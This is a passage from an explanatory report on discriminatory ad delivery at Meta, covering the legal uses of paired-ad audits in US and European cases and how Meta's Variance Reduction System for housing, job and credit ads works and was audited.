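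A company loses this protection for content that it helps to create or develop. Many courts decide this by asking whether the company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. A website that merely displays a landlord's "no children" listing has not contributed to the violation. A website does contribute if it makes every landlord answer a question about children and then hides listings from families.

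The second case resembles *Roommates*, a 2008 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Samantha Liapes et al. v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), a California Court of Appeal decision, describes it. A website that matched people with spare rooms required users to state their gender, sexual orientation and family status, then used the answers to decide which listings other users could see. The judges held that Section 230 did not protect this practice. They contrasted the website with a housing site that lets people filter their email by criteria they write themselves. Some users might exclude a racial group that way, but the site would keep its protection because it had supplied only a neutral tool.

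Platforms argue that matching ads to people is ordinary publishing, because an editor also decides which items to run and which readers to target. A federal appeals court in New York accepted a version of this argument in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a case about terrorist content. It held that using algorithms to match posts with users did not make Facebook the developer of those posts. In a California case about YouTube, judges likewise treated decisions to restrict certain videos as protected editorial choices.

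The challengers reply that they object to the platform showing an ad to some people and withholding it from others because of their sex or race, not to the ad's content. In the case of an ad for delivery drivers, they accept that the wording is lawful and that the employer opened the ad to everyone.

### What neutrally targeted pairs add

The material contribution test requires a court to separate the platform's role from the advertiser's, and a paired audit provides much of the evidence for doing so. In the 2021 driver trials, neither ad contained anything unlawful, and both were open to men and women on the same terms. If the resulting difference in audiences was unlawful, the unlawfulness must have arisen during delivery, which Facebook controlled.

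The advertiser may still share responsibility if its choice of picture or objective contributed to the skew. The strongest audit evidence against a platform therefore comes from ads with neutral pictures and the Reach objective, such as those Imana and colleagues ran alongside their main job trials.

A paired audit can show that Meta's delivery formula produced unequal audiences, but not that sex or race was among the formula's inputs. It therefore cannot show whether the software is a neutral tool. Meta can say that it applies the same formula to every ad and every user, and that the formula predicts interest. The missing evidence about inputs matters a great deal if a court asks whether the platform itself sorted people by a protected trait, but less if the court asks only whether the harm came from the advertiser's content or from the platform's choice of viewers.

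### From the housing charge to the Justice Department's complaint

In its *Charge of Discrimination* of March 2019, HUD treated Facebook's ad delivery as discrimination in its own right. It alleged that Facebook used protected characteristics to decide who saw housing ads, and compared this to an advertiser deliberately targeting or excluding people.

HUD could not cite the audits, since Ali and colleagues had not yet published theirs. But Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer who had worked on the private settlements that limited targeting, already saw the delivery algorithm as the most significant issue those settlements had left untouched, he told RISMedia. He later represented the plaintiff in the California lawsuit.

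HUD's charge led to the Justice Department's lawsuit of June 2022. According to the Equal Rights Center's complaint, the two agencies, which could demand documents, obtained information from Meta about its advertising practices during the investigation and ran their own tests of its algorithms. Besides the ads for homes in two neighbouring towns, they used the auditors' paired design to test identical housing ads that pictured either a Black family or a white one. Facebook was less likely to deliver the ads with the Black family to white users.

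The U.S. Department of Justice accused Meta of intentional discrimination and of practices with an unlawful disparate impact. It announced a settlement the day it sued, so no court decided whether either accusation was correct or whether Section 230 protected the delivery of housing ads. The settlement required Meta to change how it delivers housing ads, under supervision that the department said in January 2023 would last until 2026. The department's page on the case lists an outside firm's reports on Meta's compliance up to December 2024.

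### Insurance ads in California

Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old Facebook user without life insurance, sued Facebook in 2020 on behalf of women and older people. Two life insurance companies had used Facebook's menus to limit who saw their ads, one to men aged 30 to 49 and the other to people aged 25 to 45. Liapes also alleged that the delivery algorithm relied heavily on age and gender even when an advertiser excluded nobody.

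For that second claim, she cited two studies. The California Court of Appeal does not name them, but it quotes one as finding "significant skew in delivery" despite neutral targeting, a phrase from the 2019 audit by Ali and colleagues. The other examined more than 100,000 ads and found that credit ads more often reached a greater percentage of men. It appears to be a Carnegie Mellon study that the Equal Rights Center also cites. In that study, about 58% of credit ads reached a greater percentage of men and 42% a greater percentage of women. The study did not pair the ads, so higher prices for reaching women could explain its result. The 2019 audit is better evidence of Facebook's own role, though it tested ads for jobs and housing, not insurance.

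In September 2023, the appeal court reversed the trial judge's dismissal of the case. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which covers all businesses, requires intentional discrimination, so a neutral policy that happens to affect women more than men does not violate it. But the appeal court held that Liapes had alleged intent, because she said that Facebook had built tools that expressly used age and gender to choose who would receive ads. The court added that evidence of unequal results can help to prove intent, so a paired audit can serve as supporting evidence.

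The judges also limited how far relevance can serve as a defence. A business may treat customers differently according to conditions that anyone could meet, such as presenting a coupon, but not according to personal traits such as sex, even in pursuit of profit. Applied to ad delivery, this rule suggests that the outcome of a case could depend on which inputs Facebook's software uses. If the software favours men because they are men, Facebook can't defend it by showing that men click more often. Facebook has a much better argument if the software favours anyone, male or female, who has recently read about life insurance. A paired audit could find the same skew in both situations.

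On Section 230, the judges compared Facebook to the website in *Roommates*. Facebook required users to disclose their age and gender, gave advertisers menus for excluding people by those traits, and allegedly used the same traits to deliver ads. The judges also relied on *Vargas v. Facebook*, a Ninth Circuit ruling of June 2023 about housing ads. According to the law firm Pillsbury, that ruling held that Facebook could be responsible as a co-developer of ads that advertisers had wrongfully targeted.

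The comparison is convincing for the menus but less so for delivery. The judges wrote that the algorithm makes Facebook "more akin to a content developer", but the algorithm changes only who sees an ad, not its wording. The passages they relied on in *Vargas* don't resolve this problem, because they concern Facebook's exclusion tools. A court considering only skewed delivery would need to explain more fully how choosing viewers can amount to developing an ad.

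In *Samantha Liapes v. Facebook, Inc*, a letter to the California Supreme Court, Carl Szabo (2023) of the trade association NetChoice called the ruling unprecedented and warned that it would undermine every business that advertises online. In *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2023) objected that the judges had treated publishing an ad as if it were selling a product. He also found it implausible that anyone would shop for insurance by waiting for ads to appear, and noted that life insurers routinely set prices by age and gender.

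The objection most relevant to audits comes from ICLE (2023), a law and economics research centre. It argued that with so many advertisers, users and auctions, some correlation between delivery and protected traits is likely even if nobody excludes anyone on purpose. If plaintiffs can use such correlations as evidence of intent, it said, platforms and advertisers face almost automatic liability. This would be a serious problem if courts accepted any lopsided audience as proof, but the Unruh Act still requires intent. A paired audit can also rule out the most innocent correlations, such as those caused by who was online, but not those caused by users' real interests, so part of the objection still holds.

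The California Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in January 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Denied Review for Alleged Discriminatory Ad Algorithms* (2024). The appeals court had decided only that Liapes could proceed with her lawsuit. She would still have to prove that Facebook's software used age and gender as she alleged.

### College ads in Washington, D.C.

The Equal Rights Center sued Meta in February 2025 over the delivery of college ads. Brody calls the suit one of the few that concern only delivery. The Center's central evidence comes from ads that the auditors had targeted neutrally, so it can't rely on targeting menus that let colleges exclude Black users.

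That makes the audits far more important than they were in California. In its complaint, the Center cites the 2019, 2021 and 2024 audits and the 2022 study of faces in ads, and explains why pairing the ads excludes other causes, such as competition. The Center claims that Meta delivers ads partly on the basis of race or close substitutes for it. It also claims that even a neutral algorithm violates the D.C. Human Rights Act if it has a discriminatory effect, since the Act prohibits practices that have the "effect or consequence" of discrimination.

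The Center added a claim under consumer protection law. It alleges that Meta misleads users by saying it chooses ads for their relevance and value to each person, when race also influences the choice. The claim doesn't require proof that Meta meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled, but the statement itself must be misleading. If race plays no part in the software's predictions, Meta's description could be accurate even though the audiences are skewed.

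Meta asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that a narrower clause of the Act applied, one on ads that announce a refusal to serve certain people, and that the Center had not alleged either intent or an unjustified disparate impact. It also argued that the Center was trying to hold Meta liable as the publisher of the colleges' ads.

Judge Williams rejected all of these arguments in July 2025. She wrote that the narrower clause did not apply because nobody had accused Meta of advertising that Black users were unwelcome. She also held that pointing to the delivery algorithm was enough for the Center's disparate impact claim.

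On Section 230, the judge at the Superior Court of the District of Columbia followed a colleague's earlier decision and asked whether the alleged harm originated in content that someone else had supplied, rather than whether Meta had helped to develop the ads. She held that it was not enough for immunity that Meta would have had nothing to steer without the colleges' ads. A college ad might be harmless in itself, but the Center's complaint was about Meta's decision to send it mainly to one racial group.

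This reasoning fits ad delivery better than the California court's analogy with content development, because it doesn't treat a change of audience as a change to the ad. Its weakness is that much of what publishers do is distribute other people's content. If Section 230 doesn't cover any harm from distribution, it may protect little more than the decision to host content. Higher courts could interpret the law differently, and the District's highest court had not decided the question when Williams ruled.

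The judge also did not assess the audit, which her order does not mention, or decide whether Meta could justify the disparity. At that stage she had to accept the Center's factual allegations as true. She gave Meta until 14 August 2025 to respond to them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry for *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* lists the case as ongoing.

### When a platform can appeal

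Two rulings from 2026 may help such cases get far enough that a platform has to hand over records. Both concern social media's effects on young people, not ads. In April, the highest court in Massachusetts allowed the state's lawsuit over Instagram to continue. According to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026), the court held that Section 230 did not apply because the alleged harm came from the platform's design, not the information on it. That distinction resembles the one Williams drew between college ads and the software that delivers them.

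In August, a Ninth Circuit panel dismissed Meta's early appeal in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the panel that Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability" (quoted in MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity*, 2026) and does not protect a company from being sued. A platform that loses its first Section 230 argument in a federal court in that region will therefore usually have to continue with the case, including the exchange of evidence, before it can appeal the point. The ruling doesn't bind the courts in Washington, D.C. or state courts, such as the Massachusetts court that allowed an early appeal.

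### The European job ads

In Europe, campaigners produced the evidence with simpler tests. In 2020, AlgorithmWatch bought Facebook ads for several kinds of jobs without targeting by gender. In Germany, Facebook showed an ad for truck drivers to 4,864 men and 386 women, so 93% of its audience was male. At the same time, it showed an ad for childcare workers to 258 men and 6,456 women, so 96% of that audience was female. The male share of the audience differed by about 89 percentage points between the two ads.

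Global Witness found similar gaps in the UK in 2021. Men made up 96% of the audience for its mechanic ad and 75% for its pilot ad, while women made up 95% of the audience for its nursery nurse ad and 77% for its psychologist ad. It then extended the test to other countries. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* dates the job ads behind the Dutch case to 2022 and 2023.

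Because these tests used real job ads with neutral targeting, and several ads ran to comparable audiences, it is very unlikely that advertisers' exclusions or the number of women online caused the gaps. But neither group of researchers matched the jobs by the qualifications they required, so a platform could attribute some of the skew to differences in training or interest. The tests also don't separate the effect of an ad's picture and wording from that of the occupation, or show whether the software predicted users' responses or reacted to their clicks.

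A platform's lawyers would raise each of these points in a US disparate impact case, but the points carry less weight at the start of a case under European equality law.

### The Dutch and French decisions

EU law on equal treatment at work prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. Such a practice is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A claimant has to establish facts that make discrimination plausible, and the respondent must then prove that it did not discriminate. A claim based on an outside test can succeed even if the test leaves some explanations open, because the company has to prove any explanation it relies on.

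Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights group, brought Global Witness's evidence to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which ruled against Meta's Irish subsidiary in February 2025. According to MediaLaws, the test results created a presumption of discrimination that Meta could not rebut. The Institute was concerned that software trained on users' clicks could reinforce stereotypes if nobody monitored it. HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* quotes the Institute's objection to the algorithm showing "typically female professions" to women.

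Meta had conceded that gender could be one of the algorithm's inputs, so the claimants didn't have to prove it. They may not have needed the concession, since indirect discrimination doesn't require the software to use gender at all. Because Meta lost by failing to rebut a presumption, the decision is not a scientific finding about what caused the skew.

Meta's main legal objection was to Dutch jurisdiction. The Institute's rulings are not binding, and it cannot fine companies. According to MediaLaws, the campaigners were considering further steps and were willing to work with Meta on a less biased system.

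France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. Global Witness brought the complaint with two women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability*, by Vendan Kumararajah, reports that the evidence again included ads for mechanics shown almost entirely to men and ads for preschool teachers shown mainly to women.

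HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* reports that this too was a finding of indirect discrimination. The employers' neutral targeting and the lack of intent to discriminate did not protect Meta. Meta's three months to propose changes ended in early 2026. Like the Dutch Institute, the Defender can recommend changes but cannot order them. A claimant who wanted damages or a binding order would have to go to court.

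### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In the United States, by contrast, President Donald Trump signed an executive order in April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that directed federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allows. Agencies had to give low priority to enforcing laws and regulations on that basis, and to review their pending cases and any existing court settlements that depended on the theory.

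The order does not change the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act also allows disparate-impact claims. Private plaintiffs can still bring these claims, and judges do not have to follow the president's view of the law.

The change matters most to agencies like HUD and the Justice Department. A paired audit suits a disparate impact case because it connects a practice to an unequal result without proof of motive. An agency that will pursue only intentional discrimination can still use an audit to justify opening an investigation, or as supporting evidence, but it would also need internal documents or an admission to show that Meta knowingly used race or sex. The case HUD began in 2018 would be harder to justify under this policy if the agency had only statistics to start from.

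States and cities can still enforce their own laws. Brody presents the college case as a model for doing so while the federal government is "abandoning civil rights protections". But California's Unruh Act requires intent, so an audit is less useful there than in Washington, D.C., where the law also covers discriminatory effects. The executive order also told the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, which gives platforms another argument to try.

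Private plaintiffs also have less access to evidence before they sue. HUD could investigate Facebook for months before it brought a charge, but a private group usually has to file its complaint and survive a motion to dismiss before it can obtain a platform's records. Public audits become more important as federal agencies withdraw, because they may be the only detailed evidence available when a private plaintiff files.

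### What the platform's records would have to show

How much an audit can prove depends on the law under which someone uses it.

| Law | What the claimant must show | What an audit can contribute | What requires internal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Unruh Act | Intentional discrimination | Supporting evidence of unequal delivery | Whether the software used sex or age, and whether Meta intended that |
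| D.C. Human Rights Act (effects claim) | A specific practice that causes a disparity | A causal link between delivery and skew in the ads tested | The extent of the disparity among users in the District, and any justification |
| D.C. consumer protection law | A misleading statement about something important to users | Grounds to question Meta's claims about relevance | Whether race or a substitute for it affected the predictions |
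| Fair Housing Act and Title VII (effects claims) | A practice that causes a disparity and lacks an adequate justification | A causal link for the ads tested | Whether the practice serves a valid purpose, and whether a less unequal method would serve it as well |
| Dutch and French equality law | Facts that make indirect discrimination plausible | Enough to shift the burden of proof, even without matched jobs | Meta's evidence that the practice is justified or did not cause the disadvantage |

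An audit also reports totals, so it is hard to use on behalf of one person. If women made up 40% of one ad's viewers and 52% of the other's, some women probably missed the first ad because of how Facebook scored it, but the totals don't show which women. Liapes could learn that advertisers had excluded her age group, because the exclusions were recorded as settings. To find out whether the delivery algorithm had also kept an ad from her, she would need Facebook's log of the auctions for her feed, with the score each insurance ad received.

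To prove intent, a claimant would look for design documents and internal warnings. If engineers had told managers that an algorithm disadvantaged women and the managers had kept it unchanged, that would be much stronger evidence than the size of a skew. The absence of gender from the inputs would help Meta but would not be conclusive, because other inputs can stand in for it. An expert with access to the system could remove gender and its closest substitutes, rescore the same ads for the same users, and measure how much of the skew disappeared. The expert could also check whether the original predictions were equally accurate for men and women, which would bear on whether Meta had a legitimate reason for using them.

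## Whether Meta's correction works

Meta has changed its US ad system twice to settle discrimination claims, first with the 2019 limits on targeting and then with the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Since 2025, evidence about the VRS has come from outside auditors as well as from Meta and the reviewer it pays.

### The audience tool that ignored gender

After the 2019 settlement, Facebook replaced its Lookalike tool for housing, job and credit ads. Lookalike finds users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. Fortune (2019) reported that the new version would not consider traits such as gender. *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers* (Cormican, 2022), a post on Meta's developer site, calls this version Special Ad Audiences.

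A tool that ignores gender can still use information that varies with gender. Suppose a haulage firm uploads a list of its drivers, most of whom follow pages about truck repair. If there are equal numbers of male and female users, and 20% of the men and 4% of the women follow such pages, a tool that selects followers will build an audience that is 83% male without using anyone's gender.

Sapiezynski and colleagues tested both tools in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2022). According to Imana and colleagues, the tests showed that demographic bias persisted despite the settlement, as the early results from December 2019 had suggested. This bias arose before any auction took place, so correcting delivery alone would not have removed it, since a fair sample of an 83% male audience would still be 83% male.

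### What Meta agreed to in 2022

The second settlement dealt with both problems. A court approved it on 27 June 2022, six days after the government sued. According to the Justice Department, Meta agreed to:

- stop offering Special Ad Audiences for housing ads
- give housing advertisers no targeting options that directly describe or relate to characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act
- build a system to reduce the racial and other disparities that its delivery algorithms cause in housing ads
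- pay a civil penalty of $115,054.

The penalty was the maximum the Act then allowed, but Meta took in that much from advertising about every 32 seconds in 2021. The changes to the ad system mattered far more. Meta also chose to withdraw Special Ad Audiences for job and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover.

Meta and the Justice Department still had to decide how much disparity was acceptable. They agreed on targets in January 2023, and the department said that Meta would remain under court oversight until 27 June 2026.

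### From eligible ratio to adjusted bid

The VRS compares the people who have seen an ad with the people who could have seen it, then changes the ad's bids to bring the two closer together. Imana and colleagues describe the process from the settlement and Meta's technical papers:

1. Meta identifies the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on its platforms in the past 30 days.
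2. It counts all the ad impressions those people received in that time. A group's share of the total is its eligible ratio.
3. After the ad has run for a while, Meta calculates each group's share of the ad's own impressions, which is its delivery ratio.
4. It combines the differences between the two sets of ratios into one figure, the variance.
5. The software raises or lowers the ad's bid for the next users, depending on which change should reduce the variance.
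6. Meta keeps measuring and adjusting until the campaign ends.

The eligible ratio depends on both the number of people in each group and the number of ads they see. If an audience has 500 men who saw 200 ads each and 500 women who saw 300 each, the women's eligible ratio is 60%. The system would then try to give women 60% of the impressions, even though they are half of the audience.

Despite its name, the variance is not the quantity that statisticians usually mean by the word. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the ratios:

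Variance = ½ × Σ | eligible ratio − delivery ratio |

Suppose men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but 40% of the ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women. Each group is 10 points away from its eligible ratio, so the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10%. Halving the sum avoids double counting, since each excess impression for women is one that men lack. Moving 10% of the ad's impressions from women to men would bring the variance to zero.

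Meta calculates one variance for gender, which it takes from users' profiles, and another for race, which it divides into four groups (African American, Hispanic, white and other). It estimates race with BISG and assigns people to a group at a 50% probability threshold, so the race figures include BISG's errors.

The software adjusts a bid by applying a "VRS multiplier". In the invented auction described earlier, Ben did not see the job ad because its total value in his feed was 2 cents (1 from the employer's bid and 1 from ad quality), while the best rival's was 3. Multiplying the bid by 2.5 would raise the total to 3.5 cents, and Ben would see the ad. In Ana's feed, a multiplier of 0.4 would lower the total from 5 cents to 2.6, and she would no longer see it. Either change would reduce an excess of women in the audience, but only the first would show the ad to someone new.

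Meta (2023) describes the software that makes these choices as an offline reinforcement learning system, meaning it uses records of past ads to learn which adjustments reduced the variance. It receives the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the person who might see the ad, but not that person's race or gender. The summary must still contain information that varies with race, because otherwise the software could not raise bids more for one racial group than another and so change the racial mix.

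The correction works the same way whatever caused the imbalance, whether rival bids, clicks or Meta's own predictions, so it can be used without settling the dispute over causes. It would also remove a difference that came from qualifications, which matters more for job ads than for housing ads. But it does not correct the advertiser's choices. If a landlord's targeting produces an eligible audience that is 90% white, the people shown a perfectly corrected ad will also be 90% white.

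### Meta's case for the design

In its white paper, Meta acknowledged that concern had shifted from how advertisers target ads to how the platform delivers them. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Roy Austin, then Meta's vice president of civil rights, wrote that experts still disagreed about how to make algorithms fair but that "we cannot wait for consensus". Facebook's civil rights auditors had told the company the same thing in 2020.

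Meta does not keep users' race in its database, so it estimates race for groups of viewers with BISG, a public method that uses surnames and ZIP codes. It then adds random noise to the totals, a form of differential privacy. Imana and colleagues question what the noise protects, since anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can produce the same estimate, and Meta shares the totals only with the reviewer. They also argue that the noise makes the system harder to check, because Meta could attribute any discrepancy to it.

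The design is convenient for advertisers, who only have to label the ad and don't need to know the make-up of their audience. But Meta does not report the adjustments to them, so a landlord cannot find out how the system changed the ad's audience or cost.

### The targets and the reviewer

The settlement sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is no more than 10%, or no more than 5%, over a four-month period. It doesn't require every ad to meet these limits. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions don't count.

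Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checks the results. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. It issued five reports between June 2023 and October 2024, and each confirmed that Meta had met the targets. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the fifth, covers May to August 2024:

| Housing ads | Measure | Variance allowed | Target coverage | Coverage achieved |
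|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | Gender | 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| | Gender | 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| | Estimated race | 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| | Estimated race | 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Gender | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| | Gender | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| | Estimated race | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| | Estimated race | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta exceeded all eight targets, but about one in seven of the larger housing ads still went over the 10% limit for race, and nearly a third went over the 5% limit.

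Chance explains some of the misses among small ads. If an ad with 300 impressions drew its viewers at random from an audience that was half female, its gender variance would exceed 5% about one time in twelve. With 1,000 impressions, this would happen about one time in 600, so chance is a poor explanation for the misses among larger ads.

Guidehouse calculated the variance of every ad itself and got exactly the same coverage as Meta, which shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly. But Guidehouse used Meta's totals for each ad and had no records of individual users to check them against. To test the earlier stages of the calculation, it invented a dataset of about 9.9 million users a day and ran it through both its own version of BISG and Meta's. The two versions' totals for each racial group differed by no more than about 0.02%. Because both versions used the same method, this test doesn't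 show how often BISG is wrong.

The reviewer also looked for choices that might have made the results look better. Meta estimates the make-up of each eligible audience from a sample of about 6,000 users, which gives a margin of error of roughly 1.3 percentage points for a group making up half the audience. Guidehouse would accept samples as small as 385, which give a margin of 5 points, equal to the stricter limit. This leniency had little effect, because over 99.5% of ads had bigger samples on every day they ran.

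Raising the BISG threshold from 50% to 60% in the invented data changed coverage by about 2 points, increasing it at one limit and decreasing it at the other. The privacy noise could not explain Meta's success either, since Guidehouse concluded that noise in the real data would on average have left coverage the same or made it look worse.

These checks make it unlikely that a technical error hid a failure to comply. But Guidehouse ran no ads of its own, so it could not confirm that Meta's totals were complete. In 2023, AlgorithmWatch criticised gaps in the compliance reports and called for audits independent of Meta. The coverage figures also don't measure the effect of the VRS, because that depends on what coverage would have been without it.

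### What the tolerance allows

A variance of 10% is a small error for a group that makes up half of an audience, but it can be a very large one for a minority. If an eligible audience is 90% white and 10% Black, an ad that reaches only white users has a variance of exactly 10%, because the white share is 10 points too high and the Black share 10 points too low. The ad would count towards the target even though no Black user had seen it.

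The tolerance is also wide by the standards of a paired-ad audit. If the eligible ratio for Black users is 42%, Meta could deliver 52% of one ad's impressions to them and 32% of its partner's, a skew of 20 percentage points, and both ads would be within the limit. The skews that Imana and colleagues found between pairs of college ads in 2024 were all smaller. Meta could therefore meet its targets while auditors continued to find significant skew between housing ads.

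### The same ad with and without the system

Meta applies the VRS to ads that the advertiser declares as housing, so in their 2025 audit, Imana and colleagues ran two copies of each ad that differed only in whether they carried the housing label. They could not use real housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to label those and may reject unlabeled ones. As far as the team knew, Meta did not reject non-housing ads that carried the label.

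They chose six ads:

- a hair product, which they expected Facebook to show mostly to Black women
- golf, which they expected it to show mostly to white men
- Arizona State University and Colorado State University, whose ads had shown skew in the college audit
- insurance and a financial product, two fields that earlier audits had not tested.

They tested each ad three times for race and three times for gender, making 36 pairs. Every audience contained 30,000 North Carolina voters, split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each ad ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20 and the Traffic objective, and received at least 1,100 impressions.

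The correction clearly changed delivery by race. Variance was above 10% in all 18 race pairs without it, but below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 with it. Gender needed less correction, since variance was below 5% for 15 of the 18 ads even without the system. If real housing ads are delivered similarly, Meta could meet much of its gender target without the correction.

The correction also reduced the number of people each ad reached by an average of 9.8%, compared with an uncorrected copy, and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by an average of 12%. These are largely the same finding, because reaching 9.8% fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%.

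The likely reason is that an uncorrected ad is shown mostly to the users it can reach most cheaply. To change the mix, Meta's VRS has to show the ad to other users, for whom it scores lower or faces stronger competing ads, and the landlord pays the added cost.

### Job and credit ads

According to Austin, Meta extended the VRS to US job and credit ads in October 2023. Austin also announced that Meta would begin correcting housing and job ads in Canada that month. The settlement's targets do not apply to these ads, and Meta has not published targets of its own.

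Imana and colleagues tested the extension by running the hair-product ad under each label:

| Label on the ad | Black share of impressions | Distance from the estimated eligible ratio (42%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60–65% | 18–23 points |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% | 13–18 points |
| Housing | 43–44% | 1–2 points |

When the ad was labelled as a job or credit ad, variance stayed above the 10% that the settlement allows for housing. These figures are consistent with a weak correction or with none. The team concluded that Meta holds job and credit ads to more lenient standards. This is plausible, but they tested only one ad on three audiences. The software may also have treated a hair-product ad labelled as a job differently from a real vacancy.

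### How far to trust the audit

Only Meta knows the eligible ratio, so the auditors estimated it by averaging the delivery of all the corrected ads. This method is partly circular because if the system had moved every ad to the same wrong audience mix, the average would have been wrong too, and the variance would still have looked small.

The team also checked the baseline against audience sizes. After Meta matches an uploaded list of names to accounts, it gives advertisers the approximate size of the audience, and the team used this to estimate how many people in each group had accounts. Black users made up 43% of the matched audience and men 45%, compared with averages of 42% and 45% from the corrected ads. The check is rough, because it counts people instead of impressions and relies on the midpoints of ranges, but it makes a large error in the baseline unlikely. Circularity also doesn't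 explain why the Black share for the hair-product ad fell by about 20 points when the team added the housing label.

Competition from other advertisers may have skewed the findings on cost. The team showed the two copies of each ad to different audiences so that the copies would not bid against each other, and rivals may have competed harder for one audience than for the other. Random selection and three repetitions make it unlikely that the corrected copy always faced stronger competition, but the averages of 9.8% and 12% are estimates from small campaigns and don't show what landlords in general pay.

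To save money, the team did not repeat the race tests with the regions reversed, as earlier audits had done. They measured the effect of the housing label, which they assumed affected delivery only by switching on the VRS.

After publication, the authors corrected a miscalculation of reach and cost for men in the hair-product results. They report that the error did not affect their conclusions.

Upturn's *Minimum Standards and an Evaluation of Meta's Variance Reduction System* (2025) presents the analysis for lawyers and enforcement agencies that want to challenge such systems. Upturn has campaigned on the issue since 2018, and Korolova has worked on the main audits of Facebook since 2019, so the strongest evidence about the remedy comes from people who helped argue for one. Some of that evidence favours Meta, since they confirmed that the VRS does what the settlement required for housing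 ads.

### Three gaps in the terms

Imana and colleagues direct much of their criticism at the settlement, because Meta could meet its terms without giving more people a chance to see an ad.

Variance is calculated from impressions, not from the number of people who see an ad. If 100 men see a housing ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times, men and women each account for half of the impressions. With an eligible ratio of 50%, the variance is zero, even though the ad reached 100 men and only one woman. The auditors recommend measuring reach instead.

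Coverage gives every ad the same weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta could therefore meet its targets by correcting small ads and leaving the largest alone. To estimate how much this could matter, the team analysed almost 33,000 political ads from 2024 that together had 1.3 billion impressions. The 81% target for race allows Meta to miss the 10% limit on 19% of the larger ads. If these were the biggest in the sample, they would account for 79% of all impressions, compared with 19% if they were chosen at random.

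This calculation shows only what the terms permit, and the auditors have no evidence that Meta used that freedom. It also assumes that spending on housing ads is as concentrated as spending on political ads. The Guidehouse figures are slightly reassuring, because coverage was higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for all ads with at least 300. But an ad with 1,001 impressions is still small, and the figures do not separate out the very largest campaigns. The reviewer could settle the question by reporting coverage for ads of different sizes, as the auditors recommend.

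Finally, Meta can reduce variance by showing the ad to fewer people. Suppose an ad has 60 impressions among women and 40 among men, when each group should have half. Meta could equalize them by adding 20 impressions among men or removing 20 among women. Philosophers and lawyers call the second approach levelling down, because it makes one group worse off without helping the other.

The audit found signs of this in practice. In four of the six tests of the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of the ad when the correction was on. In a fifth, one group lost a substantial number of viewers without a corresponding gain in the other. This does no great harm when the ad is for a hair product, but if it were for an affordable flat, fewer Black and white users alike would hear about the flat for the same money. The settlement does not prohibit this, and the auditors suggest that Meta require a corrected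 ad to receive at least as many impressions as it would have without the VRS.

### Dividing the budget instead

Imana and colleagues tried a simpler method to find out whether the loss of viewers was unavoidable. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign under the VRS, again in 36 pairs.

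In the large majority of pairs, dividing the budget reached more people in each group, at a lower cost per person. This is probably because a separate budget guarantees some spending on each group, while the software can still find the cheapest viewers within each group. The VRS has to correct an imbalance after it has appeared, and in these tests it took a few hours to have an effect.

The result is good evidence that equal access can cost less than it does under the VRS. It does not show that dividing the budget would meet the settlement's targets, because the auditors' published results for this comparison cover only reach and cost. The auditors also warn that equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions. Corpus and Koenecke saw this in their Google campaign, where the same budget produced fewer views from women than from men.

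Advertisers could not adopt the method themselves. Meta's *Special Ad Categories* rules for housing, job and financial ads forbid them to select a gender or set their own bid multipliers, and few landlords would know the race of their audience. Meta could divide the budget for them using the BISG estimates it uses for the VRS, and it already offers tools that allocate budgets automatically. But it would have to sort individual users by estimated race and choose how much to spend on each group. Meta keeps individual race estimates from the VRS's software, and openly sorting users by race might be harder to defend under laws against intentional discrimination.

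The auditors present budget splitting as proof that better options exist, not as a finished remedy. They also suggest letting users switch off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit ads while keeping them for other ads, though only users who found the setting would benefit.

### After court supervision

The public record does not show whether the VRS is still running. Austin promised in December 2023 that Meta would post further compliance reports on its announcement page, but Meta has not updated the page since. The Justice Department last updated its page on the case and its page titled "Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement" in January 2025. The latest published results therefore cover August 2024, almost 22 months before court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026.

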